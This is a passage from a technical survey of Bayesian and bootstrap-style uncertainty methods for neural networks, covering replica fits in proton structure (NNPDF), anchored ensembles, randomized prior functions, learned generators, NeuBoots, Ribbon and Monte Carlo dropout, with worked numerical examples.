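Let the targets be $y=X\theta+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with known variance $\sigma^2$ and the least-squares fit $\hat\theta$ is unique. A replica with added noise $\varepsilon$ returns

$$(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}(y+\varepsilon)=\hat\theta+(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\varepsilon.$$

This is a normal random vector with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\sigma^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$. At any sample size, its distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior. *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method* (Costantini, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for correlated noise as well.

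With a normal prior, noisy targets are not enough. Suppose that each parameter has prior mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The posterior covariance is $P^{-1}$, where $P=X^{\top}X/\sigma^2+I/\tau^2$. Replicas fitted with the matching penalty have covariance $P^{-1}(X^{\top}X/\sigma^2)P^{-1}$, which is too small because nothing in it varies on behalf of the prior. Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020), in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*, show how to supply the missing part. Each run also draws a new prior mean $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and minimises

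$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\bigl(y_i+\varepsilon_i-x_i^{\top}\theta\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2.$$

The solution is $P^{-1}\{X^{\top}(y+\varepsilon)/\sigma^2+\tilde\theta/\tau^2\}$. Its covariance is $P^{-1}(X^{\top}X/\sigma^2+I/\tau^2)P^{-1}$, and since the bracket equals $P$, this reduces to $P^{-1}$.

With one observation $y$ and both variances equal to 1, redrawing only the target gives draws of $(y+\varepsilon)/2$, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Redrawing the prior mean too gives $(y+\varepsilon+\tilde\theta)/2$, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is the correct posterior standard deviation for every $y$. WBB draws for the same problem had a standard deviation of $0.29|y|$.

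### How a nonlinear model breaks the method

Now suppose the model predicts $\theta^2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the observed value is 1. A replica with a positive target $d$ returns $\sqrt d$ or $-\sqrt d$, depending on where the optimiser starts. If the added noise makes the target negative, the closest fit is $\theta=0$. This happens when the noise is below −1, so about 16% of replicas are exactly zero.

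The Bayesian posterior under a flat prior is proportional to $\exp\{-(1-\theta^2)^2/2\}$, a smooth density, so no single value has positive probability. It puts only 5% of its probability between −0.1 and 0.1, where 16% of the replicas lie. Running more replicas doesn't remove the pile-up at zero, because the method itself causes it.

For general models, Costantini and colleagues derive the full distribution of the replicas. It matches a Bayesian posterior only if the analyst picks a peculiar prior that nobody would choose in advance. Costantini (2026), in *Propagating data noise through the fit*, gives a simpler formula for small noise. Let $T_a(\theta)$ be the model's prediction for data point $a$, $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of the predictions at the best fit, and $r_a$ the prediction minus the observed value. With

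$$S=\sum_a r_a\nabla^2T_a,\qquad A=J^{\top}J+S,$$

the replicas have covariance $\sigma^2A^{-1}J^{\top}JA^{-1}$ and the usual normal approximation to the posterior has covariance $\sigma^2A^{-1}$. The difference is

$$\Sigma_{\text{replicas}}-\Sigma_{\text{Bayes}}=-\sigma^2A^{-1}SA^{-1}.$$

The difference between the replicas' spread and the Bayesian posterior's disappears if the predictions are linear in the parameters or if the model fits every observation exactly. Otherwise the replicas' spread can be smaller or larger than the posterior's. In one of Costantini's examples, the predictions lie on a circle of radius 1 and the only parameter is the angle. The replicas' standard deviation is 0.71 times the Bayesian one if the observed point is at distance 2 from the centre, and 1.41 times if it is at distance 0.5.

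The formula describes only the neighbourhood of the best fit, so it can miss the failure at $\theta=0$. With an observed value of 1, the residual is zero and the formula predicts no discrepancy. With an observed value of −1, it predicts that all replicas equal zero and that the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. Only 84% of the replicas actually equal zero. The replicas' standard deviation is 0.29 if both roots are equally likely, and the exact posterior's is 0.54. The formula correctly predicts that the replicas vary less than the posterior, but it gets the size of the difference wrong because the noise is large compared with the distance over which the model bends.

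The replicas of an interpolating network don't necessarily match the posterior, even though its residuals are also zero. With more parameters than examples, $A=J^{\top}J$ has no inverse, so the formula does not apply. Costantini suggests adding a penalty to make the matrix invertible, but this brings back the need to represent the prior.

### The dispute in particle physics

The NNPDF collaboration uses replicas to estimate parton distributions, the functions that describe how many quarks or gluons of each type carry a share $x$ of a proton's momentum. According to *Hyperoptimisation algorithm for the next generation of PDF determinations* (2026), a network with about 800 parameters represents these functions, and each replica has its own noisy copy of the data and its own random starting parameters. Physicists who search for new particles rely on the resulting uncertainties.

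Costantini and colleagues compared replicas with a Bayesian posterior in a much simpler model. They replaced the network with 36 adjustable values, 12 for each of three parton distributions, and joined them with straight lines. They used artificial data generated from a known truth.

| Artificial data | Dependence on the distributions | Replica uncertainty against the Bayesian one |
|---|---|---|
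| Scattering of other particles off protons, 2,968 points | Linear | Same |
| Proton–proton collisions, 1,027 points | Quadratic | Up to 90% smaller at low $x$ |
| Both together | Mixed | Up to 60% smaller at low $x$ |

The exact agreement in the first row follows from the linear proof. Predictions for proton–proton collisions multiply the distributions of two protons, so they are quadratic and the proof no longer holds. The two methods still agreed well at medium and high $x$. Costantini and colleagues conjecture that the data constrain the distributions so tightly in this range that their squares behave almost linearly.

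They also fitted 25 coefficients for possible new physics to 175 measurements involving top quarks, again with quadratic predictions. The replica intervals agreed poorly with the Bayesian ones. Some were much too narrow, while others were wider than the Bayesian intervals or shifted away from them. The fitting software's developers had already deprecated its replica option, warning that it was reliable only for linear fits.

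Besides the mathematical problem, there are two practical ones. In the collision fits, some replicas got stuck in poor local minima, so Costantini and colleagues repeated the fits from different starting points and kept the best one for each replica. The merged result differed considerably from some of the original results. They also tried holding back a quarter of the data to decide when to stop training, as NNPDF does in a different form. This widened the uncertainties in the linear problem, but in the quadratic problem it widened some and narrowed others.

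The toy model contains no network, so these results don't show that NNPDF's published uncertainties are too small. Costantini and colleagues say the size of the disagreement in a realistic fit, if there is any, is unknown. *Determination of proton PDF uncertainties with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Risse, Derakhshanian and colleagues, 2026) also calls it an open question. But in that paper's Bayesian fit to 1,984 real measurements, some parameters behaved nonlinearly even close to the best fit. This weakens the argument that every model is nearly linear there, although the fitted model was not a neural network either.

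NNPDF's main evidence comes from closure tests, which compare the fits with a known truth instead of a posterior. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (NNPDF collaboration, 2021) describes how the collaboration chooses a set of parton distributions as the truth, simulates an experiment with realistic noise, and runs the normal fitting procedure on the simulated data. In *Closure testing NNPDF3.0 with LHC observables* (2015), Deans writes on the collaboration's behalf that such tests "demonstrate the validity of the NNPDF methodology".

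NNPDF does not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2024 study. The nearest thing to one is *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2025), which treats the randomly initialised networks as a prior and the trained replicas as a posterior. For a simplified fit of one parton distribution, the network's output after an early phase of training is

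$$f_t=U(t)f_0+V(t)Y,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial output, $Y$ the data, and $U$ and $V$ matrices that change with training time. This makes it clear how much of the final spread comes from the starting networks and how much from the data. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Chiefa and colleagues define the posterior as whatever the fitting procedure produces. The critics are asking whether Bayes' theorem would produce the same thing.

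A closure test is the more relevant standard for someone who needs intervals that contain the truth. The Bayesian benchmark also depends on an arbitrary choice, a flat prior on each of the 36 values, and the 2024 study compared widths without measuring coverage. However, two intervals with similar centres and a tenfold difference in width can hardly both have the right coverage, so at least one method must be badly miscalibrated for the gluon at low $x$ in the toy model. Repeated closure tests on that model would show which method is miscalibrated, or whether both are.

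The result of a closure test also depends on the true curve that the experimenters choose. In *Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems*, Del Debbio, Giani and Wilson (2021) drew the true curve at random from the replicas of an earlier NNPDF fit, then fitted 40 new replicas to each simulated dataset. A curve produced by one network is probably easy for a similar network to reproduce, and the real parton distributions may be harder. Closure tests also usually assume that the experiments are consistent, and *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data* (2025) extends them to data that violate this assumption.

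### A closure test of the networks themselves

In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) ran a closure test on real networks in a simpler problem. They reconstructed a single curve, the difference between the up-quark and down-quark distributions, from 248 simulated measurements. To separate the sources of spread, they trained one ensemble on noise-free data, one on a single noisy dataset, and one on replicas of that dataset.

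Where the measurements constrained the curve, most of the replicas' spread came from the added target noise. Around the curve's peak, the replicas' one-standard-deviation band contained the truth, but the band from networks all trained on the same noisy dataset did not. Those networks are in effect a deep ensemble, so the comparison shows what a deep ensemble misses by not varying the data. But it uses only one simulated dataset, which is too little to establish how often either band would contain the truth.

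The measurements stop at about $x=0.07$, and below that the results depended heavily on the modelling choices. Elmer and colleagues multiplied the network's output by $x^a(1-x)^b$ so that it behaved plausibly at the ends of the range. Starting $a$ at 0.5 instead of 1.0 hardly changed the fit to the data, but it substantially changed both the curve and its uncertainty at lower $x$. With $a$ near 1, even networks trained on noise-free data all approached zero faster than the true curve, and their uncertainty bands missed it. Adding more noise to the targets would not correct this error, because it comes from an assumption that all the networks share.

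Networks trained on identical noise-free data still disagreed in this region. Elmer and colleagues count this disagreement as real uncertainty about a curve that the data do not determine. Costantini and colleagues treat it as a defect, since ideally every run would find the same minimum. That ideal is more suitable for their 36-value model, where the data constrain every parameter, than for a flexible network.

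### Anchored ensembles and randomised prior functions

Noise in the targets can only affect predictions that depend on the targets. Resampling and reweighting are even more limited because they don't change the target values. Suppose a network is trained on ten examples, all with a target of 0. Every resampled or reweighted dataset still contains only zeros as targets, so with a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, every run can learn a function that is zero everywhere. The runs then give identical predictions, even for inputs unlike any of the ten.

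The regression with three parameters and two examples shows what each perturbation adds. The noise and the prior on each parameter both have a standard deviation of 1, and every run starts from zero. The input $(1,0,0)$ overlaps partly with the training inputs. The input $(1,1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both training inputs, so the data contain no information about its prediction. The entries are standard deviations of the predictions.

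| What varies between runs | At $(1,0,0)$ | At $(1,1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Observation weights, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Targets, no penalty | 0.75 | 0 |
| Targets, penalty centred on zero | 0.40 | 0 |
| Targets and the centre of the penalty | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.79 | 1.73 |

Predictions at $(1,1,-1)$ vary only across the runs that also redraw the centre of the penalty, and their spread exactly matches the posterior's. The data don't constrain this prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

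Pearce and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks and call the result an anchored ensemble. Each network has its own anchor, a set of parameters drawn from the prior, and the penalty pulls the network's parameters towards that anchor instead of towards zero. The networks make similar predictions where the data are informative enough to outweigh the penalty, but their predictions differ elsewhere because each network stays close to its own anchor.

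Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer put the randomness into functions instead of parameters in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The prediction of ensemble member $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=g_{\theta_k}(x)+\beta\,p_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is a randomly initialised network that never changes, $g_{\theta_k}$ is a trainable network, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. During training, $g$ learns to make the sum fit the targets, so it cancels the random function near the data. Far from the data it has no reason to cancel it, and the differences between the $p_k$ remain.

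In a linear model the two methods are the same. If the fixed function has parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the trainable one has parameters $\theta$, their sum has parameters $\theta+\tilde\theta$. Penalising the size of $\theta$ therefore penalises the distance between the sum's parameters and the anchor $\tilde\theta$. The methods differ in deep networks, because adding two networks' outputs is not the same as adding their parameters.

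The penalty still matters when the prior is random. In the three-parameter regression, gradient descent without the penalty would fit each run's noisy targets exactly, which would increase the spread at $(1,0,0)$ from 0.79 to 0.94.

The random starting parameters of an ordinary deep ensemble already act somewhat like a prior. But engineers choose their scale to make training stable, and a penalty centred on zero tends to erase their influence. Anchors and prior functions let the user choose the prior's scale deliberately and keep training from erasing its influence.

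The user then has to choose the scale $\beta$ well, because doubling it roughly doubles the spread far from the data. Test examples similar to the training data give little indication of whether the chosen value is right. A random prior can keep an ensemble from making confident predictions on inputs unlike its training data, but the spread of the predictions there reflects the user's assumptions. As with the exponent $a$ in the proton fits, repeating the analysis with several values is worthwhile to see how much the answer changes.

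### A variational argument for perturbed ensembles

Outside linear regression, there is no proof that these ensembles sample from the posterior. Milios and colleagues tried to show something weaker, that training never makes the ensemble a worse approximation. They perturb both the targets and the prior mean, start each network at its own prior draw, and follow the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the networks and the posterior. They conclude that a small gradient step does not increase this divergence if

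$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log\tilde p\|^2\;\ge\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_i\frac{f(x_i;\theta)-y_i}{\sigma^2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2f(x_i;\theta)}{\partial\theta_j^2}\Bigr],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the perturbed version of likelihood times prior. In networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the output is piecewise linear in each single parameter. The second derivatives on the right are then zero almost everywhere, so the condition always holds.

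However, the proof wrongly sets the average product of the perturbation and the perturbed gradient to zero, although the gradient contains the perturbation. The general claim fails even in linear regression. If the current draws have the right mean but less spread than the posterior, and are independent of the perturbations, a small step reduces their spread further and increases the divergence.

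The algorithm itself can still behave well, because it starts from the wide prior. In the example with one observation and unit variances, the variance of the draws after training time $t$ is $(1+e^{-4t})/2$, which falls steadily from the prior value of 1 towards the posterior value of 0.5. Milios and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a ReLU network with two parameters and 24 data points, where the divergence fell throughout training, but the final distribution still differed visibly from the one that a Markov chain produced.

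The perturbed ensembles had a lower negative log-likelihood than a Markov chain method for neural networks on seven of nine regression datasets, and a lower one than Monte Carlo dropout on five. Several differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. On the Boston housing data, dropout did clearly better on average, at 2.44 against 3.60 for the perturbed ensembles, so a closer link to Bayesian theory did not guarantee better predictive probabilities.

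## Ways to avoid retraining for every draw

The methods described so far train a network, or partly retrain one, for every draw. On the hardware Jain and Bates used, one ImageNet network took about eight hours to train and one CIFAR-10 network about half an hour. A hundred draws of the ImageNet network would take about 800 hours, or 33 days, on one machine. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The user also has to store all 100 networks and run each one on every new input.

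Three methods train once and then produce each draw with little compute. A learned generator takes observation weights and returns a complete set of parameters. NeuBoots takes random multipliers for a network's final layer and returns a prediction. Ribbon takes observation weights and returns a small shift in the parameters of an already trained network.

### Learned generators

*Generative Multiple-purpose Sampler for Weighted M-estimation* (Shin, Wang and Liu, 2020) trains a generator network $G$ that takes the observation weights $w$ and the penalty strength $\lambda$ as inputs. Its output $G(w,\lambda)$ approximates $\theta_{w,\lambda}$, the parameters that full training with those settings would produce.

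One way to train the generator is regression on solved cases. The analyst runs the ordinary optimiser for $B$ random settings and then fits $G$ to the results:

$$\min_G\;\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl\|\theta_{w^{(b)},\lambda^{(b)}}-G(w^{(b)},\lambda^{(b)})\bigr\|^2.$$

Direct minimisation needs no solved cases. It puts the generator's output into the weighted loss $L_{w,\lambda}$ and minimises the average over random settings, with new weights at every step:

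$$\min_G\;\mathbb E_{w,\lambda}\bigl[L_{w,\lambda}\bigl(G(w,\lambda)\bigr)\bigr].$$

When the observations 2, 4 and 9 from the earlier example have weights 0.49, 1.61 and 0.16, the weighted squared error is smallest at 3.92. Regression needs this solution as a target, so it has to be computed beforehand. Direct minimisation needs only the slope of the error at the generator's current output. If the generator returns 5 for these weights, the slope is 4.9, so the optimiser lowers the output towards 3.92, where the slope is zero.

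Shin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible generator recovers the exact solution for almost every setting, provided that each weighted loss has a unique minimiser. Deep networks do not meet this condition. If a network can fit every training example exactly and is trained without a penalty, a generator can return the same interpolating parameters whatever the loss weights and still achieve the lowest possible average loss. Its draws would then all be identical, whereas separate training runs from different seeds would at least differ.

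Where the condition holds, direct minimisation keeps the generator from overfitting a fixed set of cases, because drawing new weights takes almost no computation. In a regression with 100 observations and ten coefficients, Shin and colleagues compared a directly trained generator with two others, trained on 500 and 5,000 solved cases. Those two fitted their own cases closely, but their error on new weights began to rise after about 200 iterations, while the directly trained generator's error kept falling.

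Lopes and colleagues made a similar comparison for ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty), using a linear generator. They measured error as the average squared distance between the generated and exact coefficients for new weights and penalties.

| Solved cases | Error, regression on solved cases | Error, direct minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
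| 800 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

Direct minimisation halves the error when there are 50 solved cases, but its advantage has almost gone at 200, and at 800 regression is slightly more accurate. Regression minimises the distance that the table reports, while direct minimisation penalises errors more in directions where the loss is steep. The main reason to use direct minimisation is therefore that it takes less computing. If a network takes eight hours to train, 800 solved cases take 267 days of computing, and the user could then keep the 800 fitted networks as draws.

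An imperfect generator also tends to produce draws that vary too little. Suppose a linear generator, fitted by least squares to plenty of solved cases, captures 80% of the variance of the exact solutions. Its draws have 80% of that variance, so intervals based on them are about 11% too narrow. Lopes and colleagues do not report how widely the exact solutions vary, so we can't tell whether an error of 0.03 matters.

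A generator was also tested on a real network, a classifier for the MNIST digits. Evaluating 20 penalty strengths with it took about 8 seconds, not counting the time to train the generator. Training a single network took 13 seconds, so training all 20 would have taken an estimated 260 seconds. The generated network classified 96.2% of the validation images correctly, compared with 97.1% for a network trained conventionally, so it made about 30% more errors.

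This test varied only the penalty strength and used no random observation weights, so it produced no bootstrap draws. Lopes and colleagues report no calibration measure for it. A generator for the WBB would need an input for each training image, tens of thousands instead of one, and would have to learn a much more complicated function. Even with the penalty as the only input, a generator can be too simple. In a ridge example, a generator restricted to a quadratic in $\log\lambda$ was four times as fast as cross-validation, but it chose a penalty of 0.027 instead of 0.047, and test mean squared error rose from 1.45 to 1.50.

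### Fewer inputs through grouping

Shin and colleagues reduce the number of inputs by dividing the training examples into groups, 100 by default, and giving each group one weight. In a regression with 1,000 observations, draws based on 100 groups were indistinguishable from ordinary bootstrap draws, but those based on five groups varied too little.

For a simple mean, using $S$ random groups of equal size gives draws whose variance is on average $(S-1)/(S+1)$ times the usual variance. The standard deviation is therefore about 18% too low with five groups and 1% too low with 100. The choice of grouping also adds a random error of about 7% to the standard deviation with 100 groups. More draws do not reduce this error, because all draws share the same grouping.

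Shin and colleagues timed the generator against the ordinary bootstrap on logistic regression. The generator ran on a graphics card and the bootstrap on 25 processor cores, so the comparison depends partly on the hardware.

| Observations | Coefficients | Training the generator | 5,000 ordinary refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 141 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 5,000 | 200 | 153 seconds | 540 seconds |
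| 10,000 | 300 | 164 seconds | 4,227 seconds |

The trained generator produced its draws in less than half a second. It was slower than refitting on the small problem but about 26 times as fast on the largest.

The generated draws also reproduced the ordinary bootstrap's poor coverage. With 5,000 observations, 95% intervals taken from the quantiles of the generated draws contained the true coefficients only 22% of the time, compared with 23% for intervals from real refits. A double bootstrap, which bootstraps every bootstrap sample again to correct the intervals, raised the generator's coverage to 95%. Shin and colleagues estimate that a double bootstrap by refitting would take more than 48 days on the largest problem. The generator took about four minutes, which made the correction practical.

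These models had at most 300 coefficients, whereas the digit-recognition network of Newton and colleagues has 109,386 parameters. Even a linear generator with 100 inputs would need about 11 million parameters to produce them. With 100 groups, that generator's draws could vary in at most 99 directions.

### NeuBoots: random multipliers in the final layer

In *Neural Bootstrapper*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) tried a generator that feeds the observation weights into every layer of the network, and found that it worked less well in deeper networks. The weights had most of their effect in the final layer. They instead propose NeuBoots, which applies the weights only in that layer.

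The layers before the final one turn an input $x$ into $S$ numbers, called features. NeuBoots works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into $S$ groups, one for each feature.
2. Before each pass through the data, draw random positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_S$ with an average of 1, by multiplying Dirichlet weights by $S$.
3. During the pass, multiply the loss of every example in group $s$ by $a_s$. Also multiply feature $s$ by $a_s$ before it enters the final layer.
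4. To predict for a new input, compute its features once. For each draw, generate new multipliers, apply them to the stored features and run the final layer.

Redrawing the observation weights during a WBB run would average out their effect. NeuBoots can redraw them during training because its network also receives the weights as multipliers, so it can learn a different prediction for each set of weights.

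Suppose an input has two features, 2 and 1, and the final layer subtracts the second from the first. With both multipliers at 1, the score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 give a score of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90, while multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 give a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38.

The features have no connection with the groups before training, so training has to create one that makes multiplying feature $s$ by $a_s$ change the prediction as much as retraining with weight $a_s$ on group $s$ would. For a single numerical output, a flexible enough network could achieve this to first order, because both effects are then linear in the multipliers. A ten-class classifier is more constrained, because its final layer fixes the proportions in which each feature affects the ten class scores. Those proportions are the same for all inputs,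 but the real effect of reweighting a group may favour one class for some images and another class for others.

A further difficulty is that a large network may fit every training example whatever the multipliers are. The weights on the losses then have no effect on the solution, and the multipliers only add noise to the features, much as dropout does. Shin and colleagues argue that NeuBoots differs from dropout because its random numbers also appear in the loss, but this difference matters less as the losses approach zero.

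One of their measurements suggests that such noise contributes to the spread. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the disagreement rate between predictions was 32% for NeuBoots, 23% for a deep ensemble and 10% for dropout. NeuBoots trains only one network, so its draws contain no seed variation. In all four of Jain and Bates's tasks, reweighting the data mattered less than the seed, so draws that reproduced only the effect of reweighting should disagree less than a deep ensemble. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and networks differ.

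The savings are large. Shin and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-100 with a network of 110 layers, using five networks for the ensemble:

| Method | One training pass | Prediction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 29.1 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 1,605 MB |
| NeuBoots | 29.2 seconds | 1.71 seconds | 1,605 MB |
| Dropout | 29.2 seconds | 8.45 seconds | 1,605 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 145.5 seconds | 8.45 seconds | 7,600 MB |

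For 100 draws on the CIFAR-10 test set, NeuBoots took 1.9 seconds and dropout took 112 seconds. NeuBoots is faster because it computes the features only once. Dropout applied only to the final layer could also reuse stored features, so the speedup is not specific to bootstrap weights.

Shin and colleagues also prove that, as the number of groups grows, refits with one weight per group have the same large-sample distribution as refits with one weight per example. The proof assumes that the weighted bootstrap works for neural networks, which they acknowledge nobody has rigorously shown. It also covers separate refits, not draws from one shared network, so the support for NeuBoots itself is empirical. In a small regression simulation, for example, its 95% bands contained the true function about as often as bands from 1,000 retrained networks.

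### Ribbon: a linear step instead of refitting

The method in *Ribbon* (June 2026) needs no change to the network or its training. It starts from the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ and estimates how retraining on reweighted data would change them. The estimate is a single step of Newton's method, which sets each step toward a function's minimum by dividing the slope by the curvature.

As before, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$, $H$ is the average curvature, and $v_i$ are the observation weights divided by their sum. Without a penalty, the step is the expansion behind the covariance formula for WBB draws. A penalty $r(\theta)$ whose weight stays fixed adds only its own curvature, because its slope is the same with and without reweighting:

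$$\Delta_w=-\bigl(H+\nabla^2r(\hat\theta)\bigr)^{-1}\sum_i\Bigl(v_i-\frac1n\Bigr)g_i.$$

If training stopped early and the slope of the unweighted loss isn't quite zero, subtracting $1/n$ from each example's weight still keeps the draws centred on the fitted network. Strictly, the curvature should be reweighted for each draw too, but using the average curvature means the same matrix can be used for all of them.

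For each draw, the computer generates weights, adds up the weighted gradients and solves one system of linear equations. The full curvature matrix is usually too large to store. For 109,386 parameters, it has about 12 billion entries and would take up 48 GB at standard precision. The software therefore uses a simplified matrix, or a solver that only needs to multiply the curvature matrix by vectors.

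For the observations 2, 4 and 9, the step is exact with squared loss but only approximate with a Poisson loss, where $\theta$ is the logarithm of the mean. In the Poisson case, the original fit has a mean of 5, a curvature of 5 and gradients of 3, 1 and −4. The weights from the first hand-worked run give a step of −0.22 and a mean of 4.03, whereas refitting gives 3.92. In the second run, the observation 9 gets 82% of the weight, and the step of 0.57 gives a mean of 8.86, whereas refitting gives 7.86. The error grows with the distance from the original fit, so the method works poorly when the weights are very uneven.

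These means come from evaluating the model at the shifted parameters. The regression experiments in *Ribbon* use a further approximation that is also linear in the prediction,

$$f(x;\hat\theta)+J_x\Delta_w,$$

where $J_x$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters. In the Poisson example, this gives 3.92 and 7.86, which are exactly right because the two approximation errors cancel. They have no reason to cancel in a deep network. For a classifier, the method applies the linear formula to the class scores and then converts them to probabilities, which keeps the results between 0 and 1.

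### What damping does

The step requires dividing by the curvature, which is close to zero in many directions of a large network, so small errors in the gradients would produce very large steps. Damping prevents this by adding a small constant $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature $h$, this multiplies the step by $h/(h+\delta)$. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls each draw towards the fitted network.

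With $\delta=0.1$, a steep direction with $h=1$ keeps 83% of its variance, but a flat direction with $h=0.001$ keeps only 0.01%. The data determine flat directions least, so damping removes most of the spread where a Bayesian would expect the most uncertainty. For a correct model, a normal prior that added the same 0.1 to the curvature would give about 100 times as much variance as Ribbon in the flat direction, because the prior adds its own spread while damping only shrinks the draws. Tuning the Dirichlet concentration afterwards rescales all directions together, so it cannot correct their relative variances.

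Damping also worsens the effect of interpolation. As a classifier fits its training examples more closely, the gradients and curvature of the cross-entropy both shrink. Without damping, their ratio could stay large, but with a fixed $\delta$ in the denominator, the step goes to zero.

The time saved depends on the problem. For a network with ten hidden units fitted to a noisy sine curve, *Ribbon* reports that its draws took 0.03 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for bootstrap retraining. For a 641-parameter network fitted to California house prices, its draws took 6.1 seconds, only a quarter less than the 8.1 seconds for a deep ensemble. These times exclude training the original network.

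### A check against dropout

Jain and Bates applied the same kind of linear step, known as an influence-function approximation, to a small convolutional network trained on 6,000 MNIST digits. They made 100 approximate draws with multinomial weights, changing only the parameters in the last two layers and using a damping constant of 0.00001. For comparison, they used Monte Carlo dropout in a second network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 between its last layers.

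The two sets of uncertainty estimates were correlated across test images, but the influence-function estimates were about ten times smaller. Both were estimates of mutual information, which is roughly proportional to variance, so the standard deviations of the influence-function draws were about three times smaller. Jain and Bates suggest that an approximation around a single fitted network misses the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

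This is plausible given the CIFAR-10 results, where the data part of the uncertainty was about 11% as large as the seed part. A method that captured only the data part would therefore report about a tenth of the total. But the MNIST experiments did not separate the two parts, and the dropout estimates also came from a single trained network. Dropout may partly imitate seed variation, but its spread also depends on the dropout rate, which was set to one half. Keeping the earlier layers fixed must have removed some of the influence-function spread, and damping may have removed more. The tenfold gap therefore doesn't show which method was more accurate.

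In a second experiment, Jain and Bates replaced the single fitted network with datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a network's output from the images it was trained on. Other researchers had fitted these formulas to many real training runs. Jain and Bates put 100 sets of Dirichlet weights into the formulas for CIFAR-10. The resulting uncertainties again ranked the test images much as dropout did, but were consistently smaller than dropout's. This may be partly because the formulas predict only the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for any other class. However, fitting a formula across many runs averages out the differences between seeds, so this result also fits the explanation that seed variation is missing.

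Comparing a shortcut with real refits would be more informative than comparing it with dropout. Ten refits would be enough to show whether the shortcut's standard deviation is too small by a factor of three. If missing seed variation is the cause, the user can train a few networks from different seeds, take linear steps around each one, and add the variance between the networks to the variance of the steps. Five networks require five training runs, however many draws the user takes.

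## Monte Carlo dropout and deep Gaussian processes

Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one training run, and it works with any network already trained with dropout. Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off before making predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the network many times on the same input. Each pass zeroes a different random set of units, and the spread of the outputs is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

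Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the variance of the resulting predictive distribution. If $T$ passes return $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ with average $\bar y$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\tau^{-1}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2,$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance. As with the WBB, the two terms are the aleatoric and the epistemic variance, with passes in place of draws.

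Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten already gave a reasonable estimate. They point out that prediction takes no longer than usual if the passes run at the same time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that limited hardware may prevent this, and the method is then clearly slower than a single prediction.

### The variational argument

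Gal and Ghahramani justify the method with variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In their family, the parameters that carry a unit's output to the next layer are all zero with probability $p$, and otherwise equal fixed values $M$ that training adjusts. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the family member $q$ to the posterior. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

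$$-\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ stands for the random parameters, $p(\omega)$ for their prior, and $X$ and $Y$ for the training inputs and targets.

Silencing one random set of units per example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the usual dropout loss. With a normal prior, the second term is approximately a squared penalty on $M$. Ordinary training with dropout and an L2 penalty therefore does this minimisation, and each random pass uses a draw from the fitted $q$.

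The argument also ties the penalty to the noise. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of squares, added to the average loss over $n$ examples, and the prior standard deviation is $s$, then

$$\tau=\frac{1-p}{2n\lambda s^2}.$$

With $p=0.1$, $s=1$, $\lambda=0.0001$ and 1,000 examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.47. Collecting ten times as much data without changing $\lambda$ or $s$ implicitly raises it to 1.49. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this problem in their regression benchmarks by choosing $\tau$ on validation data and deriving $\lambda$ from it.

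The derivation has a technical gap. The family gives positive probability to a parameter being exactly zero, but a normal prior gives that value zero probability, so the divergence between them is infinite. For this reason, *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes*, by Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, calls the variational objective ill-defined. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, avoids the problem by replacing each exact value with a very narrow normal distribution. This adds a large constant to the divergence, which does not affect the training of $M$ but makes the objective unreliable for comparing priors.

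### One parameter and a fixed dropout rate

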